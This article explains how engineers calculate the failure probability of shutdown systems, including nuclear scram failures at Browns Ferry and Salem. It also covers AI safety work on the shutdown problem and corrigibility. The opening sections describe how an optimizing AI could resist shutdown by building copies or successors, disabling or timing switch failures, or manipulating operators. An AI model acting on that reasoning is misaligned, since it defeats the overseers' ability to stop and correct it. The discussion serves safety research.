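# Residual shutdown failure probability and an optimizing agent's incentive to build backups

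## What a shutdown failure is, and why an agent might plan around it

The residual failure probability of a shutdown mechanism is the chance that it does not stop a system when needed. Safety engineers estimate this probability for chemical plants, refineries and nuclear reactors, because no valve, relay or computer works every time. Since at least 2015, AI safety researchers have worked on the related problem of how to build a system that pursues goals competently and still lets people turn it off. Neither field fully covers the question of how useful the engineers' estimate is when the machine can plan around its off switch.

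A chemical reactor's emergency shutdown might fail once in every thousand times the plant needs it. When the shutdown works, a sensor detects that the temperature has passed a limit, a logic unit sends a signal, and a valve closes the feed line. When it fails, the valve sticks and the reaction continues. That may be a disaster, but the reactor cannot make failure more likely by waiting to overheat until the valve is rusty.

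Suppose an AI system manages a company's computers in pursuit of some goal, and its off switch fails one time in a thousand. If the system can model its own situation, it can factor that failure rate into its plans. It could try to make a failure more likely, or it could accept that the switch will almost certainly work and arrange for its goal to advance even after it is shut down. Whether it would do either depends on what it values.

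### Demands, trips and the figure q

Process engineers have terms for most of the reactor's case. A *demand* is an occasion that calls for shutdown, and *d* is the chance that one arises in the period considered. A *trip* is the automatic or commanded action that brings the system to its safe, stopped state. The residual failure probability, *q*, is the chance that the mechanism fails to stop the system on demand, so for this reactor q = 0.001. In its guidance, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses "probability of failure on demand" for protective systems that must act no more than about once a year.

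The shutdown equipment is a *safety instrumented system*, made up of sensors, logic, and "final elements" such as valves or motors that do the physical work. This definition follows the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for process plants (IEC, 2003), which also divides required reliability into four bands called safety integrity levels.

The chance that the reactor needs its trip in a given year and does not get it is the product of the two probabilities. If a demand comes in one year out of ten, that chance is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in ten thousand. This calculation is valid only if the trip is no more likely to be broken when a demand comes than at any other time. That condition can fail by accident, as when a fire creates the demand and also burns through the cable. An agent with a reason to keep running could also deliberately make the trip more likely to fail when it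 is needed.

Estimating q is also difficult. The IEC separates random hardware failures, which result from wear and similar degradation and occur at predictable rates, from systematic failures, which have a definite cause such as a design error or a bad procedure. Engineers cannot put a statistical rate on systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. A failure that an agent causes deliberately looks much more like a systematic failure than a random one, so a q based on wear data would not cover it.

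### Optimizers, backups and successors

An *optimizer* is an agent that picks the available action with the highest *expected utility*. An outcome's utility is a number that measures how well the outcome serves the agent's goal. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the action leads to that outcome.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. Suppose its operators will press the off switch tonight, and the switch fails with probability 0.001. If the robot keeps running it will win 1,000 more games; if it stops it will win none. Counting one unit of utility per game, the expected utility of leaving everything alone is

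0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 0 = 1.

An optimizer compares that expected value of 1 with the expected value of every other action it could take. The switch works with probability 0.999, but that case currently adds nothing to the robot's expected wins. An arrangement that won just two games in that case would add 0.999 × 2, or 1.998, about double the expected wins from a stuck switch. This comparison doesn't depend on the robot having feelings about its own survival. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, allows readers who object to talk of an agent's "wanting" something to take it as "acts like it wants", which is all the calculation assumes.

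Such an arrangement is a *backup*: anything an agent sets up so that its goal still advances if the first means fails. The simplest backup is a copy of the agent on another server. Another is a *successor*, a separate agent that the first one builds or starts and that carries on its goal. A successor need not resemble the first agent in other ways. *Posthumous influence* is a wider term for every effect that an agent arranges in advance and that occurs after its shutdown, whether through a successor, a program on a timer or a contractor it paid beforehand.

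Omohundro expected rational systems to protect themselves in this way, by replicating or by creating "proxy agents" that promote the same utility. He also expected them to spread the copies out, because damage tends to be local and losing any one copy would then matter less. On his account, an agent with backups would still resist shutdown, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of any other agent's.

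An agent can also have a reason to build backups when its goal is to be shut down. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose systems whose only final goal is their own shutdown. A stuck switch would keep such a system from reaching its goal, so its backup would be a second way of bringing about shutdown. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers a similar design and warns that, before shutting itself down, the system might launch additional powerful AI systems to make sure it had succeeded.

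Arbital's *Shutdown problem*, an entry in an online reference work, covers both motives in one sentence. It describes the ideal behaviour as suspending safely to disk, without leaving behind a hidden copy that pursues the old goal, and without taking over all the matter in the universe "to make absolutely sure the original AI stays shut down". Taking over all matter is an extreme case, but it follows from the same premise as leaving a hidden copy, which is that a small q is still more than zero.

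### The shutdown problem

In Thornley's formulation, the shutdown problem is to design an agent that meets three conditions:

1. It shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button.
2. It does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. It otherwise pursues goals competently.

Some existing systems are easy to turn off, such as Thornley's example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero does not know that people could shut it down and could not stop them if it did, so what it wants, if anything, does not affect whether they can. Thornley contrasts it with Robot, an imagined agent that knows about its off switch and can interfere with it. An agent like Robot might disable the switch, make promises or threats, copy itself to new servers or block access to its power source.

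The agent must not *cause* the button to be pressed, because an agent that wanted its button pressed could do harm to get people to press it. The agent must also be competent. Thornley worries that if the only agents anyone can reliably turn off are useless, some developers will build useful agents that nobody can turn off.

The problem goes back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which calls a system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. The paper also requires a corrigible system to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and to preserve the programmers' ability to shut it down as it modifies itself and creates new subsystems. It may build other agents only if they are corrigible too.

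That last demand covers successors directly, but it doesn't specify how much time and effort an agent should spend on keeping its shutdown behaviour intact. Soares and colleagues reject "at all costs" as an answer, because an agent with that instruction might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. No amount of checking brings q to exactly zero, so such an agent might never have a reason to stop.

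Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares the two formulations and then narrows the problem. He leaves out repair and preservation, and replaces the button with a shutdown request of any form. He drops the ban on causing such requests because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage one. He requires good shutdown behaviour only in specified circumstances, especially when the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

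The preservation requirement that Thorstad leaves out matters a great deal for backups, though. An agent could satisfy Thornley's three conditions as written, stopping when someone pressed the button, and still have a successor running elsewhere. Thornley would hardly welcome this, since he lists copying to new servers as a way of resisting shutdown. But the wording of the conditions doesn't exclude it, unless "shuts down" covers everything the agent has started.

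The two formal models also leave out q. In Thornley's first theorem, the agent shuts down immediately once someone presses the button, and the probabilities concern only whether anyone presses it. In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent observes whether the button is pressed and then chooses its final action, again with no hardware in between that might fail. This simplification is reasonable for studying incentives, but it means the theorems don't show what an agent would do about a switch that fails once in a thousand times.

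### Three failures under one name

"Shutdown failure" can refer to three events. In the first, nobody gives the command when shutdown is needed. HSE counts an operator who has to act as part of the safety system. It puts the typical chance that the operator fails to take the correct action at one in ten, or at best one in a hundred if the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. IEC also requires engineers to include any human action in their performance calculations.

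If an operator who fails one time in ten has to press a switch that fails one time in a thousand, the chance that the plant does not stop is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.1009. Counting the operator as part of the mechanism therefore raises q from 0.001 to about 0.1, and making the switch a thousand times more reliable would barely lower it. An agent can also try to influence the operator. Soares and colleagues mention psychological manipulation of the programmers alongside physical interference with the button.

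In the second event, the command arrives but the mechanism does not act, for example because a valve sticks, a relay fails, or an agent has disabled the code that was supposed to halt it. Most people have this kind of failure in mind when they ask how reliable an off switch is, and it is the part of the problem for which engineers have the best data.

In the third event, the original stops while a copy or successor keeps running. This has no real counterpart in the reactor, and a log of the trip would record a success. *Human Control* (2023) offers a formal model with separate variables for the human's request and for whether the AI system "and any subagents" has shut down. An early decision by the agent can create subagents that do not obey. The system as a whole then cannot shut down even if the original responds faithfully, so making the original's switch more reliable does not prevent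 this failure.

Even where there is no copy, what counts as stopping can be unclear. IEC defines a safe state as the state of the process when safety is achieved, and adds that in some situations this state lasts only while something keeps controlling the process. Soares and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that has begun to construct a building. Dropping control of its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if it first takes down what it has built, parts of the agent have to stay active for hours or days.

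### What could settle the question

The evidence comes from four sources, each with limitations. Engineers have methods for calculating q and records of how real trips have performed, but the machines in those records did not plan. Decision theory deals with planning directly but assumes agents far more orderly than any that exist. Experiments give actual AI models a shutdown instruction, usually in staged settings. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for instance, turns any trajectory (the sequence of steps an agent takes in a task) into a shutdown test. Incidents outside the laboratory are less artificial but harder to interpret.

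None of these can give a single answer for all agents, because the value of a backup depends on the goal it serves. Thorstad makes the related point that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human preferences, and that some of these could weigh against staying on. This complicates the usual argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself. The chess robot has a reason to care about its one-in-a-thousand chance because it has no other goals.

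Theorists have also proposed agents designed to treat the figure differently. Some would be indifferent to whether a shutdown event occurs. Others would ignore the probabilities of running for a longer or shorter time, such as the agents that *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes to train. Goldstein and Robinson's agents would prefer that the switch work.

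## How engineers calculate the chance that a trip fails

Engineers have to calculate the reactor trip's one-in-a-thousand chance of failure because observing it would take too long. If the plant needs its trip once in ten years and the trip fails once in a thousand demands, the expected wait for the first failure is ten thousand years. Engineers decide how reliable the trip needs to be, design one, and work out its failure probability from the failure rates of its parts. The standard IEC 61508 sets the rules for electronic safety systems in every industry, and IEC 61511 adapts them to process plants such as refineries.

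### From a hazard to a target

Analysts first list the ways the plant could cause serious harm if it had no trip, identify the events that could start each one, and estimate how often those events happen. Suppose the reactor's cooling control fails about once in ten years, and each failure would lead to a runaway reaction if nothing stopped it. Somebody then has to decide how often a runaway is tolerable. If the limit is once in 2,000 years, or 0.0005 per year, then q, the probability that the trip fails when it is needed, can be at most 0.0005 / 0.1 = 0.005. Engineers also express this as a risk reduction factor of 200, which is 1 divided by q.

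Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, describes a version of this procedure called layer of protection analysis. The analyst takes one initiating event, finds the risk reduction needed to meet the target frequency, and converts it into a probability of failure on demand for the safety instrumented system. HSE lets analysts divide the reduction between the trip and other systems, so a mechanical relief valve that worked nine times in ten would relax the trip's target from 0.005 to 0.05. Without the valve, a second cause of runaways, as frequent as the first, would tighten the target from 0.005 to 0.0025.

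The target determines the safety integrity level. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop guide from an industry group, gives these bands for trips that act on demand:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
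| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The reactor's target of 0.005 falls in SIL 2. The SIL bands stop at 10⁻⁵, so a plant that needs a millionfold reduction can't get all of it from a single trip.

A system needs more than a low enough failure probability to qualify for a SIL. According to HSE, IEC 61508 also sets minimum levels of hardware fault tolerance and prescribes software methods for each SIL. The designer has to model the system, predict its reliability and compare the prediction with the target. The plant's operator then has to show that the system still meets the target once it is installed, operated and maintained.

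### One channel and a yearly test

A channel here means one complete route from sensor to valve. It can fail safely, by tripping when nothing is wrong, or dangerously, by becoming unable to trip. Built-in diagnostics catch some dangerous failures almost at once. The rest, called dangerous undetected failures, stay hidden until someone tests the channel or the plant has to trip. They usually account for most of q.

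Plant operators look for these hidden faults with a *proof test*, which Lundteigen and Rausand's *Testing and Maintenance* defines as a planned periodic test designed to reveal all of them. At the reactor, technicians might feed the sensor a false high temperature once a year and check that the valve closes.

Write λ for the rate of dangerous undetected failures and τ for the time between tests. If the rate is constant, the probability that the channel has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. This probability starts at zero, climbs in nearly a straight line to λτ, and drops back to zero once technicians have tested the channel and repaired any fault. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* (the letters stand for reliability block diagrams), average it over the test interval:

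PFDavg = (1/τ) × ∫ λt dt, from 0 to τ, = λτ/2.

The half appears because a failure at a random moment stays hidden, on average, for half a test interval.

Suppose λ is one failure per million hours and τ is a year, or 8,760 hours. Then PFDavg is 0.00876/2, or about 4.4 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 range and just meets the reactor's target of 5 × 10⁻³. PFDavg is also the share of time the channel is out of action without anyone knowing, here about 38 hours a year.

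Those 38 hours are an average over many channels and many years, and most channels have no hidden downtime in most years. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with twice this failure rate would pass its yearly tests for about 56 years before failing one. A plant with 25 such components would find a fault about every two years. Engineers therefore pool records from many plants. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, publishes a handbook of failure rates for this purpose, which Hauge (2021) describes in *New handbook* as one of the broadest such databases in the world.

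On the day before the test, the chance that the channel is broken peaks at 8.8 × 10⁻³, which is above the average and well above the reactor's limit. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) point out in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, SINTEF's handbook for the calculation, that a system can meet its target on average but miss it at the peak. The average is the right figure to use if demands come at random times, but not if something could choose the day a demand comes.

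### A second channel, and what the two share

The designer can reduce the chance of failure by adding a second sensor, logic unit and valve, so that either channel can stop the reaction. Engineers write this arrangement as 1oo2, for "one out of two". If the channels fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time t is (λt)², and its average over the interval τ is (λτ)²/3.

The divisor is 3 because technicians test both channels on the same day, so both are most likely to be broken in the same late weeks of the interval. Multiplying the two averages would give 4, because it ignores this overlap. With the figures above, PFDavg is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 170 times lower than for one channel and inside the SIL 4 band.

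That figure is hard to trust because the channels are unlikely to be independent. A common-cause failure disables both at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause from the coupling factor, which is whatever the channels share that exposes both to that cause. For example, solids might clog a pipe connection that feeds two pressure sensors, or one technician might miscalibrate both. Alarms and trips can also share parts. At the Buncefield fuel depot, a faulty level switch disabled both an alarm and the automatic pipeline shutdown (Brazier, 2025, *Buncefield failures aligned to the hierarchy of risk control*).

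The usual correction is the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It treats a fraction β of each channel's failures as failures that disable every channel, and the remainder as independent. For two channels this gives

PFDavg = [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2.

With β at 5%, the independent term is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ and the common-cause term is 2.19 × 10⁻⁴. The total is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is in the SIL 3 range. Common causes account for about nine-tenths of the failure probability, and adding the second channel reduces that probability by a factor of 18 instead of 170.

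A third channel would barely help. If any one of three could stop the reaction, the independent term would drop to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, but the common-cause term wouldn't change, so PFDavg would still be about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. As long as β is 5%, adding channels can't bring PFDavg below a twentieth of its value for a single channel. The simple model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that every common-cause failure disables every channel, when some disable only two of three. Even so, once there are two or three channels, the designer gains more by making them different from each other than by adding another.

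The calculated failure probability depends heavily on β, and estimates of β are not very reliable. IEC 61508 has engineers derive it from a checklist of 37 questions about matters such as physical separation, diversity of equipment, procedures and training. The resulting β lies between 0.5% and 5% for logic units and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that even designers find many of the questions ambiguous and that the scores look arbitrary. Raising β from 1% to 10% in the example above increases PFDavg from 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, so the same hardware could count as SIL 4 or SIL 3. The 61508 Association finds that engineers typically use the most conservative value without a proper evaluation, which at least errs on the side of safety.

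Separation also matters between whole systems. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes offshore platforms with a process shutdown system, an emergency shutdown system and a fire and gas system. If all three ran on one logic unit, its failure could remove every layer of protection at once, so regulators require sufficient independence. However, the process and emergency shutdown systems sometimes share a shutdown valve for practical reasons, with separate control valves to operate it, which makes them only partly independent.

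### Adding up a whole trip

Designers usually duplicate a trip's sensors, logic and valves separately, rather than building two identical routes side by side. They then calculate PFDavg for each group and add the three results, because the trip fails if any group fails.

The 61508 Association works through a trip that protects against high pressure. It has three pressure transmitters, two of which must agree, redundant logic modules, and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. The first calculation gives a PFDavg of 1.29 × 10⁻³ and a risk reduction factor of 777. The valves contribute 1.05 × 10⁻³, about four-fifths of the total. The logic modules together contribute 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, so replacing them with ones that never failed would barely change the PFDavg.

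Three sensors require a higher β than two, and correcting for this lowers the risk reduction factor in the guide's calculation from 777 to 717. Allowing for proof tests that miss some faults lowers it further, to 295. Both corrected figures are still within SIL 2, but although the hardware is unchanged, the final figure is less than half of the risk reduction first claimed.

### What a proof test misses

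The formula λτ/2 is valid only for a perfect test. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen define a perfect test as one that matches the conditions of a real demand, reveals every hidden fault without creating new ones, and is followed by repairs that leave the channel as good as new. They consider these requirements unrealistic but sometimes close enough to reality.

A test can miss some of the ways a device fails. In an example from The 61508 Association, technicians time a valve as it closes, watch it travel its full distance and inspect it visually, but do not check whether it leaks internally when shut. Leakage makes up 15% of the valve's failures in the historical data, so the test covers 85%. Hauge and colleagues describe a gas detector that passes its test because technicians inject the test gas through a special port, even though dirt blocks the main ports, through which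 gas from a real leak would have to enter.

Faults that a test cannot reveal accumulate until a demand exposes them or the plant overhauls the equipment. If a test finds a fraction C of the hidden faults, and overhauls come at a longer interval T, then for one channel

PFDavg = Cλτ/2 + (1 − C)λT/2.

If the yearly test of the reactor's single channel finds only 80% of faults and engineers overhaul the channel every ten years, PFDavg rises from 4.4 × 10⁻³ to about 1.2 × 10⁻². The channel then drops to SIL 1, and its PFDavg is more than twice the target. Most of that PFDavg comes from the one-fifth of faults that the yearly test cannot find.

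Testing more often helps with the faults a test can find, but a full test of a shutdown valve usually means stopping the plant. The usual compromise is *partial stroke testing*, which moves the valve perhaps 15% of its travel, enough to show that it isn't stuck without disturbing the process. If a partial test every two months finds 80% of the hidden faults and a full yearly test finds the rest, PFDavg for the single channel drops from 4.4 × 10⁻³ to about 1.5 × 10⁻³.

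A company can also use partial tests to save money by running the full test less often. With the same partial tests, it could run full tests a little over four years apart and keep its original failure probability of 4.4 × 10⁻³. Rausand and Lundteigen list both uses, so an outsider can't tell from a plant's use of partial stroke testing whether the plant has become safer.

Repairs also add downtime. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a two-channel system has a PFDavg of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, and each repair takes a month. If the plant keeps running with both channels disconnected during repairs, this adds 1.46 × 10⁻³ to the PFDavg, more than fifty times the original figure. Disconnecting only the broken channel cuts the addition to 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, and stopping the plant during repairs removes it.

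### Spurious trips

Engineers could easily build a trip that almost never failed to act if it didn't matter how often it acted without cause. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives the example of a fire detector that responds to reflected sunlight. Adding a second valve that can stop the flow on its own makes a dangerous failure less likely but doubles the rate of spurious trips, because either valve can close by accident.

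IEC 61508 classes failures that cause spurious trips as safe failures, but the plant still loses production, shutting down and restarting stress the equipment, and start-up is itself hazardous. Operators who have seen many false alarms may lose confidence in the system. A spurious trip can sometimes create danger directly, as when a valve closes the outlet of a vessel that is still filling. IEC 61511 therefore requires designers to estimate the spurious trip rate and consider it, but doesn't specify how.

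Engineers commonly install three sensors and trip the system when two agree, so that one false reading does not cause a trip. If the channels were independent, this would triple the failure probability compared with 1oo2, because there are three pairs whose failure would block the trip. The increase is much smaller when failures can share a common cause. With β at 5% and the same failure rate as before, the failure probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ for two out of three and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ for 1oo2, a small loss of safety for far fewer false alarms.

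### Faults without a failure rate

Everything so far concerns hardware that wears out. IEC 61508 asks engineers to quantify only such random failures and to control systematic ones through good procedures, although the beta factor indirectly accounts for some systematic failures. Hauge and colleagues think this leaves out too much. Their method, which the Norwegian oil industry uses widely, counts five kinds of systematic failure: software faults, design errors, installation errors, excessive stress, and mistakes in operation or maintenance. Their examples include a valve installed backwards and a trip left in override after technicians finished their work.

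They argue that systematic failures can make up most of the total. They also complain that manufacturers often claim failure rates at least ten times lower than what plants have observed, partly by excluding any failure they can attribute to the user. IEC's caution is understandable, but leaving out systematic failures amounts to estimating them at zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

SINTEF's method adds a separate term for failures that no routine test can reveal. One example is a programming error introduced during an update, in a part of the shutdown logic that the tests do not exercise. Another is a valve that closes during every test but lacks the force to close against full process pressure. Testing more often does not reduce this term. If it were 10⁻³, the two-channel trip with a calculated PFDavg of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ would fail about once in 800 demands, and even weekly testing could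 not bring that rate below one in 1,000.

In the pressure example, the logic modules' tiny contribution of 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ covers only the electronics, not whether the program is right. Redundant modules that run the same program share its errors. Hauge and colleagues present the results of such calculations as a basis for comparing designs and following trends in operation, not as the true failure probability.

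### Credit for a human operator

Some trips depend on a person who sees an alarm and presses a button. HSE assumes that a typical operator fails one time in ten. That does not meet even the lowest band, SIL 1, which requires a failure probability below 0.1. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* applies the same limit. It lets an alarm and the operator's response together count for a risk reduction of up to 10 as a "low integrity" function. Anyone who claims more has to treat the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system.

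The conditions for that further credit leave the operator little to decide. For each safety-related alarm, the industry guidance that HSE cites calls for a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and for training in how to carry it out. The alarm also has to stand out from all others and stay in view while it is active. A person who first had to work out whether a shutdown was justified, perhaps while colleagues argued to keep running, would presumably fail more often than HSE's best figure of one time in a hundred.

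### What the calculation takes for granted

A figure such as 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ is therefore conditional on several assumptions, some of which engineers can relax by adding terms to the formula:

- **Failure rates are constant.** A valve that has worked for ten years is as likely to fail next month as a new one. Hauge and colleagues note that this may be a simplification for some equipment, and that past performance under one set of conditions may not carry over to another.
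- **Tests and repairs have a known effect.** Either they restore the channel to new, or engineers know what fraction of faults they miss.
- **The model includes the dependence between channels.** In practice β has to stand for every shared cause that nobody has modelled separately.
- **Systematic faults are absent or have their own estimate.** The basic formulas cover only failures that arrive at a steady rate.
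- **The plant does not influence its own trip.** As a share of downtime, PFDavg equals q only if the timing of demands is unrelated to the trip's condition.

Engineers try to design systems so that the last assumption holds. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend PFDavg for trips that operate independently of the plant's control system, and HSE wants engineers to identify and account for any shared power supply, wiring route or maintenance crew. Separation is not always possible. Lundteigen cites railway signalling, where control and safety are one system and engineers have to build all of it to the safety standard. In a chemical plant the assumption is usually reasonable, because a control system that shares no parts with the trip cannot damage it.

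## What the operating record of shutdown systems shows

Nuclear reactors have the longest and best-studied record of real trips. In a reactor trip, or *scram*, control rods move into the core within seconds and absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In 2003 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed two decades of evidence in *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* and judged that the trip system probably fails less than once in ten thousand demands. Two failures in the early 1980s strongly influenced that estimate and the rules.

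### Browns Ferry and Salem

On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama scrammed the reactor during a routine shutdown for repairs. According to the NRC's *Failure of 76 of 185 Control Rods to Fully Insert* (1980), 76 of the 185 rods stopped partway, all on the east side of the core. Lanik (1981) puts this at about 80% of the rods on that side. After a second attempt, 59 rods were still partly out. The fourth attempt got them all in, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Never Isn’t Quite Long Enough*.

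Each of the 185 rods had its own hydraulic piston, but the rods were not independent ways of slowing the reaction. A moving piston pushes out water, and all the pistons on one half of the core emptied into the same large pipe. On the east side, that pipe already held water. The first scram filled the remaining space, the pressure on the two sides of the pistons evened out, and the rods stopped.

Almost three weeks later, NRC was "essentially confident" that water in the pipe had caused the failure, but could not fully explain how the water got there. The usual theory is a blocked drain, although nobody ever found the blockage (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Fission Stories #107*). In August, NRC staff identified another way the pipe could fill (NRC, *Failure of Control Rods to Insert During a Scram at a BWR*, 1980). A gradual loss of air pressure could open some valves slightly and let in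 enough water within minutes, without moving any rods.

At Salem 1 in New Jersey, two circuit breakers in series supplied power to the control rods, and opening either one would have dropped the rods into the core. On 25 February 1983, neither breaker opened when the automatic trip signal arrived. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later, which worked because the manual trip used a separate mechanism inside the same breakers, as *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* explains.

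Both breakers had also failed three days earlier, and operators had tripped the reactor by hand then too. According to NRC (1983), the plant's owner did not recognise the earlier failure until staff re-examined a computer printout on 26 February. By then operators had restarted the reactor and the breakers had failed a second time. A successful manual trip can hide the failure of an automatic one, so a record of trip failures can miss some if staff don't check carefully after each trip.

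NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the breaker failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance. NRC had warned plants about closely related problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981. The second breaker was a backup for the first, but it was of little use because the same poor maintenance had affected both. The plant was lucky that the reactor was at low power and the operators were already at the right control panel. NRC calculated that in reactors of this make, pressure could pass a safety limit 100 seconds after a failed trip if nobody acted.

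### The rule that followed

Engineers argued about the reliability of reactor trips throughout the 1970s. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* describes estimates ranging from one failure in a thousand reactor-years to fewer than one in a million. These estimates depended heavily on which reactors an analyst counted. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) compares an industry estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per demand with an NRC estimate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The industry counted 110,000 trips without a failure, most of them on naval reactors. The NRC counted about 700 reactor-years and included one failure at a German plant.

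After Salem, NRC issued a rule in 1984 without waiting for this argument to be settled. *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram* covers cases where an expected kind of disturbance occurs and the trip fails. It required boiling-water reactors such as Browns Ferry to have a second system for inserting the rods and another for injecting boron, which also absorbs neutrons. Pressurized-water reactors such as Salem needed equipment to stop the turbine and start backup cooling. Most of this equipment must differ in design from the trip system and be independent of it from the sensor's output to the final device.

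This approach suited Browns Ferry better than Salem. At a meeting of NRC's advisers, W. Kerr asked how a second, different scram system would address a problem caused by poor maintenance and management, since a badly run plant could neglect both systems. In December 1984 NRC decided not to require a second scram system at plants built by Westinghouse, which had designed Salem's reactor. It instead required them to connect the automatic signal to the mechanism that had worked by hand at Salem, and to test equipment properly after maintenance. Eide and colleagues conclude that the new connection would have prevented the Salem failures.

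The NRC's 2003 review found no total failure of a trip system since the rule. All four makes of US reactor met the goal of at most one dangerous failed trip per 100,000 reactor-years. A voluntary effort to reduce the number of demands had contributed more than the equipment the rule required for limiting the consequences of a failed trip. Automatic scrams fell from about four per reactor-year in 1983 to one every two reactor-years after 1997. Cutting the demand rate, d, by a factor of eight cuts the rate of failed trips, dq, by the same factor, even if the probability that a trip fails on demand, q, stays the same. It also gives engineers fewer chances to see a trip fail, which makes q harder to measure.

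### Estimating q without any failures

Westinghouse reactors had 1,845 unplanned trips between 1984 and 1995, and the trip system never failed completely. This record doesn't show that q is zero. Eide and colleagues estimated it at about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ (0.5/1,846), using a standard statistical method that in effect counts zero failures as half a failure. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from about one in a million to one in a thousand.

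They thought this estimate was too high and built a *fault tree*, a logical model of which combinations of part failures would prevent the trip. They used about 15,000 event records to estimate how often parts failed. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1999) did the same for General Electric's reactors, which had 1,277 unplanned trips and no complete failure. NRC (1998) covers the designs of a third maker, Combustion Engineering. The table gives the average estimates of q.

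| Reactor maker | Automatic trip only | With an operator who can trip by hand | Share from common causes (automatic only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | about 95% |
| General Electric | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | over 99.9% |
| Combustion Engineering | 6.5 to 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 to 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ (three design groups) | about 99% |

Common causes account for a larger share than the nine-tenths in the earlier two-channel example. For General Electric's design, combinations of independent failures contribute less than 6 × 10⁻⁹, so an analyst who ignored common causes would have underestimated q by a factor of about a thousand.

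The evidence about those common causes is thin, though. Nearly half of the Westinghouse figure comes from the chance that two circuit boards, one in each half of the trip system, fail together. Eide and colleagues counted no actual case of this, so they estimated the probability from failures of single boards and from how often other parts had failed together. Maintenance work did disable both boards at one plant in 1989, but they left that case out because the plant was shut down and staff found the fault before restarting.

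General Electric's reactors came closer to a real failure. In 1984, 183 of the 187 valves that release the control rods at one plant had deteriorated because of an unsuitable seating material, though not all had failed. Eide and colleagues believed that plants caught problems like this in time because they had to test a tenth of their rods every four months. But similar faults appeared in 1994, and Eide and colleagues doubted that the industry was learning from them as well as it should.

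Counting actual failures gives much higher estimates than the fault trees do. NRC's review counted one failure in 10,182 demands for Westinghouse reactors up to 1995, more than four times the fault-tree result, and one in 8,119 for boiling-water reactors, about twenty times the fault-tree result. The review treated Salem's two failures as one, and counting both would double the Westinghouse rate.

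Both methods are defensible. The direct count includes every common cause that has defeated a trip, whether or not anyone had thought of it beforehand. The NRC staff preferred it for that reason when they drafted the rule. But it also counts Browns Ferry and Salem forever, even though plants have since changed the drains and breakers. The fault trees use only data from 1984 onwards, so they leave out both events.

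The fault trees are probably more accurate for the equipment they describe, but they can only include failures that somebody has thought of. For example, when NRC wrote the rule, nobody had considered that distorted fuel could make control rods go in slowly or stop short. This happened later, when plants began leaving fuel in the reactor for longer and some of it became distorted.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Eide and colleagues assumed that a General Electric reactor would fail to shut down only if at least a third of its rods stayed out. An older study had set the limit at three rods, and Eide and colleagues give this as a major reason why that study's estimate was higher. At Browns Ferry, 41% of the rods stopped short, which would have been a failure by either standard.

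### How much an operator helps

In the Westinghouse model, an operator who can press the manual trip button lowers q by about three-quarters. The operator fails one time in a hundred when the alarms work, and half the time when most of them don't work. The manual signal bypasses the two circuit boards that contribute most to automatic failures.

The operator makes less difference at a General Electric reactor, because a manual trip cannot free a stuck valve. Eide and colleagues assumed that this operator also fails one time in a hundred, which lowers q from 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. If the operator failed one time in ten, as HSE assumes, q would be only slightly higher, at about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. The operator's effect depends most on how much equipment the manual trip shares with the automatic one.

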